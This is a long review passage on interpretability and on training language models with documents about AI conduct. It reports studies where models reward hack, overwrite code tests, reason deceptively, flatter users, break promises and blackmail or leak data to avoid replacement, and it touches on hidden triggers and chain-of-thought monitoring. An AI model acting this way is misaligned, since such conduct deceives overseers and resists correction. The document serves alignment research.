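Researchers have examined the network's activations to find out whether a model that broke a rule had the rule available at that moment, which tests of behavior can't show. Their results support three different accounts. A new fact may be stored in layers where the model's reasoning can't use it. Finetuning may push the activations in one direction without storing anything like a rule. Or training may link things that occur together, whether or not one follows from the other.

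### Layers, the residual stream and patching

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, keeps a long list of numbers (a vector) for each token in its context. Each vector passes through a few dozen layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Part of each layer, called attention, moves information from one token's vector to another's, and the rest works on each token separately. After the last layer, the final token's vector determines the next word.

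In activation patching, researchers save activations from one run of a model, use them to overwrite the activations of another run, and see how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Jang and colleagues used this method when they swapped activations between two ways of asking for a capital. Patching shows whether changing a point in the network changes the answer, whereas a probe can show only that information is present there. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) points out that patching results can vary a lot with the prompts and the scoring.

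### Facts in the wrong layers

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues used patching to study the gap between recalling facts and combining them. They finetuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. The models had known at most 6% of these facts beforehand. For example, a model might learn that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. A chaining question then asks which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. An intersection question asks what two facts have in common, such as which protein carries two given drugs.

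The researchers define the gap in two ways:

accuracy gap = *A*(recall) − *A*(use)

time lag = *T*(use) − *T*(recall)

*A* is accuracy at the end of training. *T*(recall) is the first pass through the data after which the model can state all the facts behind a question. *T*(use) is the first pass after which it answers the combined question correctly and keeps doing so for ten passes.

In one experiment, researchers finetuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B for each chaining question. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. The copies could recall their facts after 10.9 training passes on average and chain them after 16.9, a lag of 6.0. The lag excludes copies that never answered the chaining question correctly, so it understates the delay. After 30 passes, every copy recalled its facts but only 33% answered the chaining question correctly,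 an accuracy gap of 0.67. Training all the weights instead reduced the lag to 2.3 passes and the gap to 0.41.

To find out where the facts were, the researchers developed a method called self-patching:

1. They give the finetuned model a chaining question and save the vectors for the entity it starts from, such as "embryo", at one layer.
2. They run the same question again and put the saved vectors in place of that entity's vectors at a different layer.
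3. They let the remaining layers finish and check whether the answer is now correct.
4. They repeat this for every pair of layers, and for copies of the model saved at different points in training.

The patch uses nothing from outside the model, so if it works, the model probably already had the information it needed, but in a layer where that information didn't have the right effect.

Before a model had memorized the facts, patching rarely helped. Around the time it memorized them, patching began to work for some pairs of layers. Among the copies of Llama 3.1 8B that eventually learned to chain, at least one pair fully restored the answer at that point in 73% of cases, while the unpatched model was right in 12%. With more training, patching worked for more pairs until the model no longer needed it. In copies that never learned to chain, the number of working pairs stopped growing before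 the model could answer without a patch.

The researchers also finetuned models on 1,000 facts at once. These are the results for the biomedical facts:

| Model | Recall | Chaining | Chaining, best patch | Intersection | Intersection, best patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 44.0% | 79.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% | 77.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% | 79.5% | 92.1% |

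The patched figures are a best case because Dai and colleagues counted a question as recovered if any pair of layers gave the right answer. Choosing the pair therefore required knowing the answer. A model with 36 layers has 1,296 pairs, and some might work by luck. As a control, the researchers inserted vectors from an unrelated question, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's chaining score only to 19.4%. But they inserted each vector only at the layer it came from, which gives a 36-layer model 36 chances per question instead of 1,296.

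Luck probably doesn't explain most of the gain, though. The pairs that worked best followed a pattern in which vectors from early or late layers were moved into the middle. Largely the same pairs worked when the researchers took the vectors from a plain recall question about the same entity. For comparison, asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason in two written steps, which requires no knowledge of the answer, raised its chaining score to 39.0%.

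### Why the facts stay where they are

Dai and colleagues explain these results with what they call knowledge–circuit misalignment. Finetuning stores a new fact where it is easiest to recall directly, often in very early or very late layers. Reasoning that combines facts takes place mainly in the middle layers, which don't receive the fact in a usable form.

Training then loses most of its effect before it can correct this. The model trains only on single-fact questions, with a loss of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives the correct answer. The pressure to raise that answer's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, which falls from 0.5 when *p* is 0.5 to 0.001 when *p* is 0.999. Once the model has memorized a fact, there is almost no pressure to change how the fact is stored, and no training question requires the model to combine facts.

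Earlier studies had proposed similar explanations. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) found that training didn't push small transformers to store a fact in their upper layers unless it used that fact as the second step of an inference. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), moving vectors from later layers to earlier ones often let models answer two-step questions they had got wrong, which suggested that they complete the first step too late. A late first step can't explain why moving vectors from early layers to middle layers also helps.

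But storing facts in the right layers may not be enough. Balesni and colleagues forced Llama to store two facts in the right order, and it still couldn't combine them. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) likewise found that training a model on facts in the position of the second step wasn't enough for it to combine them. The new facts also had to share a representation with facts the model had practiced combining.

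Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, question whether models go through the steps in order. On questions that join four facts, they could read the final answer from Llama 3 8B's activations at about layer 4, but the first intermediate answer only at about layer 6. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. If so, a patch might help by strengthening recall rather than by moving a fact to where the model needs it. But they found no such inversion on two-fact questions, the kind Dai and colleagues used.

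Dai and colleagues also turned their explanation into a training method. They add a term to the loss that makes an entity's vector in a middle layer more like its vector in a later one:

loss = answer loss + λ · ‖*h*(middle) − *h*(late)‖² / ‖*h*(late)‖²

Here *h*(middle) is the vector halfway through the network, *h*(late) is the vector three quarters of the way through, and λ sets the strength of the added term. Training treats the late vector as fixed, so only the middle one changes. The models still train only on single facts, and nobody patches them during the test.

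With λ = 1, chaining accuracy rose from 8.5% to 16.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B. It rose by about a fifth in two small Llama models, for example from 13.2% to 15.7%, and recall stayed near 98% in all four models. Accuracy didn't improve when the researchers applied the same term to the tokens just before the entity, so the position matters. These results are better evidence for the explanation than the patching scores, because the method doesn't depend on knowing the answers. But the best model still got more than four out of five chaining questions wrong.

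All of these tasks concern facts, and each question, unlike the weather question to Pangolin, specifies the lookups it requires. A rule might still be stored where it can't influence the choice of language, but Dai and colleagues didn't test rules of conduct.

### A constant push in one direction

Finetuning can also change behavior without giving the model anything to look up. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) finetuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks from earlier studies of out-of-context reasoning. In one, which Evans mentions, a model trained on risky (or safe) choices has to describe its own attitude to risk.

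The researchers applied LoRA to a single layer and recorded the vector it added to the activations at each token. They compared 20 tokens from a training example with 20 from an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet before Trafalgar. The added vectors almost all lay along the same line, whatever the text. So instead of a set of responses to particular inputs, the finetuning had mostly learned a steering vector, a fixed direction *v* that it adds to the activations *h*:

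*h*(new) = *h* + α*v*

Wang and colleagues extracted this direction and added it to the original model, which could then describe the trained behavior too. They also trained such a vector from scratch, without LoRA, and it worked at least as well on every task except one with a hidden trigger. When they translated the direction learned from safe choices into words, the top ten included "lowering", "cautious" and "reductions", but also "clarinet".

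One proposed explanation is that the original model already represents concepts such as caution and uses them for many purposes, including choosing between bets and describing itself. Pushing the activations toward caution would then change all of these behaviors at once. The model could behave cautiously and say that it is cautious without either one causing the other, and without having to store or recall the sentence "I avoid risks".

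This account fits general tendencies best. In two other tasks, the model had to work out which city or mathematical function a code name stood for, and the researchers added the trained vector only at the code name. Vectors for a code name that stood for Tokyo worked only in a few middle layers. For a single function, training with different random seeds produced quite different vectors, and none closely resembled the difference between the model's activations for the code name and for the function's real name. It is therefore less clear that these vectors pointed to a concept the model already had.

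In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models trained to write insecure code. The finetuned model described this habit correctly in 85% of its answers, and the original model with one trained steering vector did so in 87%. The directions for risk-taking and insecure code were nearly unrelated, and a vector for one worked poorly for the other. Such training does not seem to share one general direction for self-description.

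### Does training on descriptions work this way?

The models in these experiments learned from examples of the behavior or from data about a coded city or function, not from documents that state a rule. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did study models trained on synthetic documents. They averaged the change in activations over the first few tokens of unrelated web pages, then added this average back to amplify the change. When they asked a model trained on false baking facts for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about cakes.

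Document training produces a constant push, which may explain why such models bring up their subject where it isn't relevant. But the push mostly carries the subject of the documents, and the false fact seems to also depend on something else. Mixing in web text removed most of the push. This also weakened the false belief in Llama 3.2 1B, but weakened it much less in two other small models. If the models had learned only the push, the belief should have disappeared with it.

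A constant push also has trouble explaining behavior that depends on the situation. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) finetuned versions of Qwen3-32B on documents about why people use AI assistants. One version was trained on documents that described users as mostly wanting to exploit others, and another on documents that described them as mostly wanting to help. The models then played a game in which they could send part of $10 to a partner. The amount sent was tripled, and the partner could return some of it.

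The model trained on text about exploitative users sent $0.08 on average to a person whose record showed ten exchanges with little returned. It sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return. Training that made the model meaner in general would have lowered both amounts. A second model, OLMo 3.1 32B, also sent more to the device than to the person after this training, though the difference was smaller.

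Kumar and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect by steering the models along directions associated with personas and negative emotions. At moderate strengths, this changed the amounts by at most $0.13. However, they chose those directions in advance and didn't use Wang and colleagues' method of extracting the direction that finetuning had added, so a different direction could still explain part of the effect.

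### One mechanism for sound and unsound inferences

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the same mechanism leads finetuned models both to draw correct conclusions from new facts and to invent false ones. They finetuned five models on facts about invented people. The training data gave both a city and a language, such as Paris and French, for one person in five, and only a city for the others. They tested whether the models could supply the missing languages. In four other versions, the link between the two facts was arbitrary, for example between a person's profession and a color.

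The models ranked ten possible answers, with rank 0 as the best. On the real link between cities and languages, the correct answer had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13. On the arbitrary links, the average was usually below 2, the score a model would get if it knew only that the answer was a color and guessed which one. Qwen-2-7B did much worse on two of these links, with average ranks of 4.55 and 3.63. The arbitrary links therefore did affect the models' rankings, but unevenly.

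Huang and colleagues call the inferences from arbitrary links hallucinations. The term seems harsh, because the link held for every person whose color the model had seen. But these inferences show that a model can learn such a link even when there is no reason to think that professions determine colors.

They then prove that a very small transformer with one layer must behave this way. The argument runs roughly as follows:

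1. To answer a question about Raul, the network adds two numbers for each possible answer, one that depends on the name "Raul" and one that depends on the kind of question. The numbers form a table with a row for each answer and a column for each name or kind of question.
2. Many tables fit the training data perfectly. Of those that put each right answer ahead by a fixed margin, gradual training favors the smallest, but "smallest" depends on how the network stores the table.
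3. If the network stores it as a single matrix, training minimizes the sum of the squared entries. The data never say what Raul speaks, so his language entries shrink to zero and all the languages tie.
4. Transformers actually store the table as a product of two matrices. Training then favors a small nuclear norm, a measure that is low when columns are multiples of one another. The cheapest way to store Raul is to make his column resemble those of other people in Paris, who speak French.

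A simplified table with two people shows the difference between the two measures:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | *x* |

The training data fix three of the entries and leave *x* open. The sum of squares is 3 + *x*², which is smallest when *x* = 0. The square of the nuclear norm is 3 + *x*² + 2|1 − *x*|, which is 5 when *x* = 0 and reaches its minimum of 4 when *x* = 1. Minimizing the nuclear norm therefore gives the answer that Raul speaks French.

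In the full proof, the correct answer for people like Raul leads every other answer by at least

min(√(*m*(both) / *m*(one)), 1)

where *m*(both) is the number of people per city whose language appears in training and *m*(one) the number for whom only the city appears. If one person in five has both, the lead is at least √(1/4) = 0.5. The formula doesn't depend on whether cities have anything to do with languages, so it applies equally to professions and colors.

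The proof covers a network with one layer in which the researchers fix how much attention each token receives. Large models have many layers and already store a great deal of knowledge, so the proof illustrates a tendency but can't predict how often those models make errors.

The setup only partly resembles the chatbot experiments in which GPT-3 also saw demonstrations of three extra chatbots. The model can predict French for Raul because Alice also lives in Paris, but none of the three extra chatbots was described as answering in German. For Pangolin's rule, *m*(both) was zero, so the formula doesn't guarantee any lead. To follow the rule, GPT-3 had to learn the more abstract link between being described as doing something and doing it, which the proof doesn't cover.

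How far a new link spreads also depends on how the model stores what the cases have in common. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, used a novel in which every place in Europe has a crab on its emblem. They taught models that Paris has one and tested whether the models would also give one to Munich. Across 70 kinds of fact and eleven models, the best predictor of whether the link spread was how accurately a simple probe could read the shared property, here the continent, from the original model's activations at the name. Within each model, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92. The model's ability to recall the continent was a weaker predictor, which supports the view that a model can know a fact in a form that new learning can't build on.

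### What each account predicts for a conditional rule

Suppose documents describe a new rule for Pangolin, which is to answer in German when the user asks about the weather and in English otherwise. The simplest forms of the three accounts predict different errors.

| Account | Weather question to Pangolin | Other question to Pangolin | Weather question to another chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stored in the wrong layers | English, but German after a suitable patch | English, even after the patch | English |
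| Constant push | German more likely | German more likely | German more likely |
| Association | German more likely | German somewhat more likely | German somewhat more likely |

The constant-push account can explain some conditional behavior. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the model had to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. They added the same vector to the last token every time, and the model still chose correctly on nearly all new examples of the kind it had trained on. The vector apparently changed which earlier tokens the last one attended to, so its effect differed when the trigger was present. When the researchers restored the original model's attention queries, which determine what each token attends to, in every layer, the trigger stopped working. However, the model was trained on examples of the behavior, and it failed to report that it had a trigger.

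*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), which studies image generators, notes that the simplest LoRA update adds a fixed direction in an amount that depends on the input. If that amount were large only when Pangolin's name and the weather appeared together, a single direction could implement the whole rule. The account would then no longer predict German everywhere, so an experiment has to test the direction as well as the replies.

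Researchers could distinguish between the accounts by training one model only on documents about the conditional rule and on ordinary web text. Each document would also mention an irrelevant detail, for instance that the users who ask Pangolin about the weather live in Oslo. Because full German replies may be rare, the researchers would measure the probability that a reply begins in German.

The researchers would first patch Pangolin's vectors from one layer to another, using a pair of layers they had chosen using other chatbots' rules. If this produced German for weather questions but not for others, the model must have stored the rule together with its condition and failed to use it. Next, they would take the average change that finetuning made to the activations and add it to the original model. If every chatbot then became more likely to answer in German, adding the same change every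 time would be enough to explain the behavior. Finally, they would ask Pangolin about something other than the weather and mention Oslo. An association learned from the documents should make German more likely there too, although the rule requires a reply in English.

More than one of these tests could succeed. Huang and colleagues' account concerns which links training creates, while Dai and colleagues' concerns where in the network the model stores them. A model could therefore learn a link to Oslo but store it where it has little effect. It would then answer the Oslo question in German only after the patch.

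## Training on documents alone

A developer can't write an example for every situation an assistant will meet, so it matters how well a description of good conduct works without examples. Researchers test this by training a model on documents about some conduct, then giving it only generic training, such as ordinary chat or mathematics problems. Three groups have run experiments close to this, and they disagree about how much behavior changes.

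### Documents about reward hacking

A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is judged instead of doing what the user wanted. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), working at Anthropic, generated two sets of documents about reward hacking. In one set, Claude reward hacks whenever it can, and in the other it never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking without giving examples of it. They also use words related to rewards and machine learning about equally often, so exposure to the subject can't explain a difference between models trained on one set and models trained on the other.

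The "always" set contained 149.9 million tokens and the "never" set 92.3 million, and base models were trained for three epochs on their set. The models then did tasks that slightly encouraged cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications. The prompt included a few honest responses to show the format and an instruction to reason in a scratchpad that no overseer would see. XL is one of a series of internal Anthropic models of different sizes, and Haiku is a separate model.

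| Model and measure | No documents | "Never" documents | "Always" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL: reward hacking | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| XL: reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Haiku: reward hacking | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Haiku: reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

The "always" documents nearly doubled XL's rate of reward hacking. But more than 90% of its responses still contained no reward hacking, even though it had been trained on lengthy descriptions of Claude taking every chance to do it. The measure is also loose. One criterion counts "overly complex or pretentious language" in a description of a painting as a hack, and an honest model could easily write that way.

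Model size had a clearer effect on the reasoning than on the hacking. After training on the "always" documents, every model reasoned more about maximizing reward, and the increase was greater in larger models. Reward hacking rose in every model except L, and Hu and colleagues don't know why L was different. Larger models may therefore be more likely to mention what they have read but not reliably more likely to act on it.

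Some of the effect doesn't depend on written reasoning. In another test, users state their political views and then ask a political question. The model can flatter them by choosing the answer they would favor. Hu and colleagues briefly trained Haiku with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its answers. The version trained on the "always" documents then gave flattering answers a higher probability, even when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning first.

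More realistic training removed the worst effects. After the format training alone, the "always" version of Haiku tried to overwrite the function that tested its Python code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the version without documents. Hu and colleagues then replaced the format training with either finetuning on conversations or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless replies. Both reduced the rate to zero or to within the margin of error of zero. Deception also returned to normal, except that one form of the reinforcement learning left deceptive reasoning at 1.5% instead of 0.1%.

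Milder effects sometimes survived further training. Models that had read the "never" documents still hacked less after the reinforcement learning, but not after the finetuning on conversations. Hu and colleagues think this is because finetuning trains the model on replies from elsewhere, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own replies.

Later training can also bring back an effect that seemed to be gone. In a further experiment, chat finetuning reduced reasoning about reward to very low levels in all the models. The researchers then rewarded the models on tasks where hacking counted as success. All of them hacked more, but those trained on the "always" documents reasoned about reward far more often than the rest. As with LLaMA-7B and the German film reviews, the documents had changed what the model could easily learn next, and a test right after chat finetuning would not have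 shown this.

### From two-option questions to realistic tasks

Tice and colleagues added documents about AIs to a small model's pretraining data. Documents about AIs that behave well made up only about 1% of the training text, but they reduced the model's misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Removing most text about AI had a much smaller effect. Documents about AIs that behave badly raised the rate to 51%.

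Each test question describes a scenario, such as an AI designing its own successor, and offers a good and a bad action. For each of the 2,671 questions used for these figures, the training data contained about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the good action and avoids the bad one for stated reasons. To choose the good action, the model only has to recognize what it has read, which is closer to recall than to applying the rule unprompted.

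To check whether the model had only learned the answers to particular questions, Tice and colleagues also tested it on 1,503 questions based on a textbook, for which they had written no documents. The good documents reduced misaligned choices on these questions from 40% to 6%, while the bad ones made no difference. The model had therefore learned more than particular answers, but the textbook questions cover similar dangers to the other questions and have the same two-option format.

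The effect of the good documents also persisted through chat finetuning, which included 150,000 conversations about safety, and further training on preferred replies. When the system prompt called the model helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good documents chose the bad option 9% of the time. A model that had the same later training but no added documents chose it 34% of the time. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models, with 6.9 billion weights, were too weak for long tasks with tools, and that they didn't try reinforcement learning for reasoning.

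OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) covers both of these gaps. Korbak and colleagues took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and made three versions. One was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens), the second on as many about badly behaved AIs, and the third on neither. All three then had the same reasoning training on mathematics, code and similar problems, with no safety training.

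On the two-option questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller than in the original study. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions.

The differences between the versions mostly disappeared in seven chat tests, which covered areas such as deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations and compliance with OpenAI's published rules. The version trained on good documents did about as well as the one trained on bad documents on five of the tests, better on a blackmail scenario, and worse on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. The three versions had similar average scores in tests where the model acted as an agent, such as trying to solve coding problems that are impossible without cheating.

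### Documents about Claude's constitution

Kutasov and colleagues report a much larger effect on a test very different from the training documents. Their blackmail scenario resembles the simulated office in which Alex could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, a situation that the constitution doesn't mention. They trained base models on documents about the constitution, then on a small set of generic chat transcripts. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% when they used a large collection of documents that emphasized stories about admirable AIs.

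Training on more text reduced the rate further, from over 60% to 25% with a varied set of over 300 million tokens, and the rate was still falling at 350 million. Models trained on documents that imitated ordinary web text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, answered questions about the constitution best and misbehaved least. Open-ended discussions of the constitution, similar to a student's report on a national constitution, also worked well.

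The stories worked in much smaller amounts. In an early experiment, 14 million tokens of fiction significantly reduced misbehavior on the blackmail test and similar ones, although the stories didn't cover the tests' situations. The researchers later added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, in which an AI sets healthy boundaries or stays calm in a hard conversation, and the narrator describes its thoughts. Adding these stories reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the other documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the emphasis on mental health matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would work.

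They also tested whether the effect lasts through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a Haiku-sized model, one with only generic finetuning and three trained first on the constitution documents, then gave all four reinforcement learning for harmless behavior. The versions trained on documents kept their lead. Only one of those three had no further training on conversations chosen to show good conduct, so it is the fairest test of training on documents alone.

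Models with better recall of the constitution also blackmailed less, which Kutasov and colleagues take as a sign that the models had partly internalized it. But the models were trained on different amounts of text, and training on more text could improve recall and reduce blackmail without one causing the other. During reinforcement learning, recall of the constitution improved but answers to open-ended questions about values did not, and the researchers can't explain why.

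In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), the team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing Gemini's good traits. The first versions were better at listing the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. After the team spent weeks revising the documents and the training, behavior improved on most of its tests, but not all. A correlation between recall and behavior across finished models could easily hide this early stage, when recall had improved but behavior was still unreliable.

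### Why the results differ

| Study | Subject of the documents | Tokens | Later training | Effect on behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Whether Claude reward hacks | 92 or 150 million, read three times | Format training, or chat training | A few percentage points, mostly gone after chat training |
| Tice and colleagues | AIs in dangerous scenarios | About 5.5 billion | Chat and preference training | Bad choices down from 34% to 9% |
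| OpenAI | The same scenarios | 340 million | Reasoning training | Small on two-option questions, none on average in agent tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and stories | Up to about 350 million | Generic chat training | Blackmail down from 65% to 19% |

The choice of test matters, since the results for OpenAI's three versions moved closer together as the tests became less like the documents. Tice and colleagues accept that the similarity between their documents and questions may be the main reason the documents worked so well. On the one scenario both companies used, their results differ less than the headline results suggest, because good documents also reduced blackmail in OpenAI's model.

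A shortage of text is a weaker explanation. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may not have been enough, but Anthropic saw large effects with a similar amount. Hu and colleagues found changes after about 14 million tokens, and most of the change in reward hacking occurred within 59 million. Tice and colleagues reduced bad choices to 0.9% by adding half a billion tokens at the end of pretraining. The rate was 9% when they spread ten times as much text throughout pretraining. After chat training, the two versions scored about the same.

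There is better evidence for the role of later training. Hu and colleagues showed directly that it can erase what documents have taught. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of later training, using documents that describe a charter AI dispatchers follow when they assign crews to trading ships. The crew that the charter favored was also the cheapest in the training tasks, but not in the test. Having read the documents raised the model's rate of following the charter by 34 points when it trained on example answers, but by only 8 points when it trained by reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

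A version that reasoned in writing had read the charter in documents before this training. It sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues can't yet tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was failing to apply them.

This could explain why the effect faded at OpenAI and lasted at Anthropic. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct mathematics and code, while Anthropic's rewarded harmless behavior, which is also a goal of the constitution. Nobody has compared the two kinds of reinforcement learning on models trained on the same documents.

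Training on documents can even have the opposite of its intended effect when other training conflicts with it. Models that learn to cheat on coding tasks often begin to misbehave in unrelated ways, and a prompt that describes the cheating as acceptable during training can prevent this. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to get the same protection by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 200 million tokens of documents. The model's answers then endorsed reward hacking, including its own hacks, and kept endorsing it when challenged. But after the model learned to hack, its misbehavior scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over repeated runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. The prompt still worked. Documents that linked hacking to particular ethical views did produce those views in models trained to hack, so Jose and Stastny think documents can create a new association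 more easily than they can override an old one.

The order of training may also matter. Højmark and colleagues trained o3 checkpoints on documents after reinforcement learning. The late checkpoint had usually broken its promise, but it kept the promise in most runs after training on about 20 million tokens of documents, which included the claim that the grader rewards honesty. However, those documents described what earns reward, and a model that has just been through reinforcement learning may be especially ready to act on that information. A fair test would train one model on the documents before reinforcement learning and another on the same documents after it.

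The most obvious difference between the companies' experiments is that Anthropic's documents were largely about Claude's own character, while OpenAI's were about fictional AIs. Kutasov and colleagues tested part of this explanation by comparing several kinds of document, including some that describe Claude as following the constitution and some that describe AIs in general as doing so. Neither kind worked as well as the imitations of web text and the open-ended discussions, so the form of a document seems to matter too. But all of these documents were based on the constitution, so the comparison doesn't show how OpenAI's scenarios would have affected the same model. Fiction itself doesn't seem to be the problem, because Anthropic's stories worked well. Tice and colleagues, however, got poor results from stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. In an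 online discussion of an earlier version of the study, they suggested that another set of their stories had perhaps a twentieth as many direct descriptions of how the AI should behave as their main documents.

Some of these documents also do more than describe behavior. Anthropic's instructions for generating them allow quotations from Claude and sample conversations, and the stories narrate good behavior from the character's point of view. To test how much such material contributes, Baines and colleagues took two of the charter's rules and replaced every document that showed a model following them with text that only described models doing so. The documents then improved compliance with those two rules less than before, in both models they tried. These models had also trained on examples of the other rules, so the result may not carry over exactly to training on documents alone.

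Documents that only state facts about the world may have less effect on a model's behavior. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training a model on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis changed the sentiment of its answers to direct questions but not its behavior on related tasks.

Finally, training on documents about AI ethics may improve behavior just by making the subject more prominent, whatever conduct the documents describe. On the blackmail scenario, both of OpenAI's document-trained versions behaved better than the version trained without extra documents, even though one of them was trained on stories of AIs behaving badly. Kutasov and colleagues compared their models with ones trained without the document stage, so some of their improvement could have the same cause. Training another copy on documents about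 a Claude that ignores its constitution would show how much of the fall from 65% to 19% depends on what the documents describe.

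## Training on documents and then on examples

Training on documents gives a model a description of a rule but little practice in acting on it. Training on examples has a different weakness, because any limited set fits more than one rule. Developers can combine the two by first training the model on documents that describe the rule and why it exists, then on a limited number of conversations in which an assistant follows it.

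Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first train a model on machine-written documents that discuss a model spec, or constitution, which is a developer's written account of how its models should behave. They then finetune the model on conversations that follow the spec. They suspect that finetuning on conversations alone often fails in new situations because the conversations don't show which principle is behind the behavior.

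Suppose an assistant declines to open a colleague's private messages in every training conversation. The model might learn to respect privacy, or it might learn to refuse any request that mentions messages. Both lessons produce the same replies in training, so training rewards them equally. They lead to different replies only in new situations, such as when a user wants help finding one of their own messages.

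### One set of cheese preferences, two values

Li and colleagues' simplest experiment uses conversations in which an assistant states preferences such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". Someone might say this because they value affordable things, favor American products, or just like cream cheese.

The researchers wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, one explaining them by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then finetuned both on identical cheese conversations. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Copies trained on the documents and ordinary chat data, but not the cheese conversations, showed the values less strongly.

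The documents clearly mattered, but they could have done so in two ways. They might have made the model more pro-American by themselves, or they might have changed what it learned from the cheese. Baines and colleagues separated these possibilities when they repeated the experiment on six models. With *T* as the strength of a value in the model's answers, they computed

interaction = *T*(both) − *T*(examples only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither)

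For example, the model might prefer the affordable item 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 60% with documents only, 50% with examples only and 80% with both. The documents would then add 30 percentage points when the cheese conversations follow and 10 when they don't, so the interaction would be 20 points.

Of the twelve results from six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five could not be distinguished from zero. Llama showed an interaction for pro-American values (0.16) but none for affordability (−0.04), and Mistral Nemo showed the reverse. In three models, the copies trained on documents about American values were more pro-American without the cheese conversations than with them. These results make it less certain that documents reliably change what a model learns from examples, but they don't refute the original study, because Baines and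 colleagues ran each condition once and had to reconstruct some of the materials.

The same researchers' crew-assignment task gives stronger support, because its training examples fit both following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew to maximize profit. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion weights, on one of three sets of documents and then on the same examples, and tested it on cases where the charter and profit conflict. It followed the charter 90% of the time when the documents were about the charter, 37% when they were unrelated, and 5% when they were about dispatchers who maximize profit.

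### Misbehavior in an office

Li and colleagues also tried the recipe on a more serious problem, using a test that resembles the simulated office with the email assistant Alex. The model discovers that the company may replace it and that it could prevent this by leaking confidential information or endangering an employee. The spec explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The training conversations are single exchanges without tools, so they look nothing like the test, but the spec directly addresses the motives that the test exploits.

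For comparison, the researchers finetuned other copies on the conversations alone. The stronger baseline included written reasoning about the spec, as in the finetuning stage of deliberative alignment. The table shows the share of runs in which the model misbehaved, and the figures Baines and colleagues got when they retested the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Retested | Qwen3-32B | Retested |
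|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Examples with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples with reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

Li and colleagues say that neither documents nor examples alone work nearly as well as the two combined. This is clearly true for Qwen2.5. But for Qwen3, training on examples that included reasoning was enough to remove most of the misbehavior, and adding the documents reduced it by only three more points in the retest.

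Documents could also replace written reasoning in the examples. For both models, training on documents and then on conversations without reasoning worked better than training only on conversations with reasoning. This matters to developers who want to avoid training a model's chain of thought directly because they hope to use that chain of thought to monitor the model.

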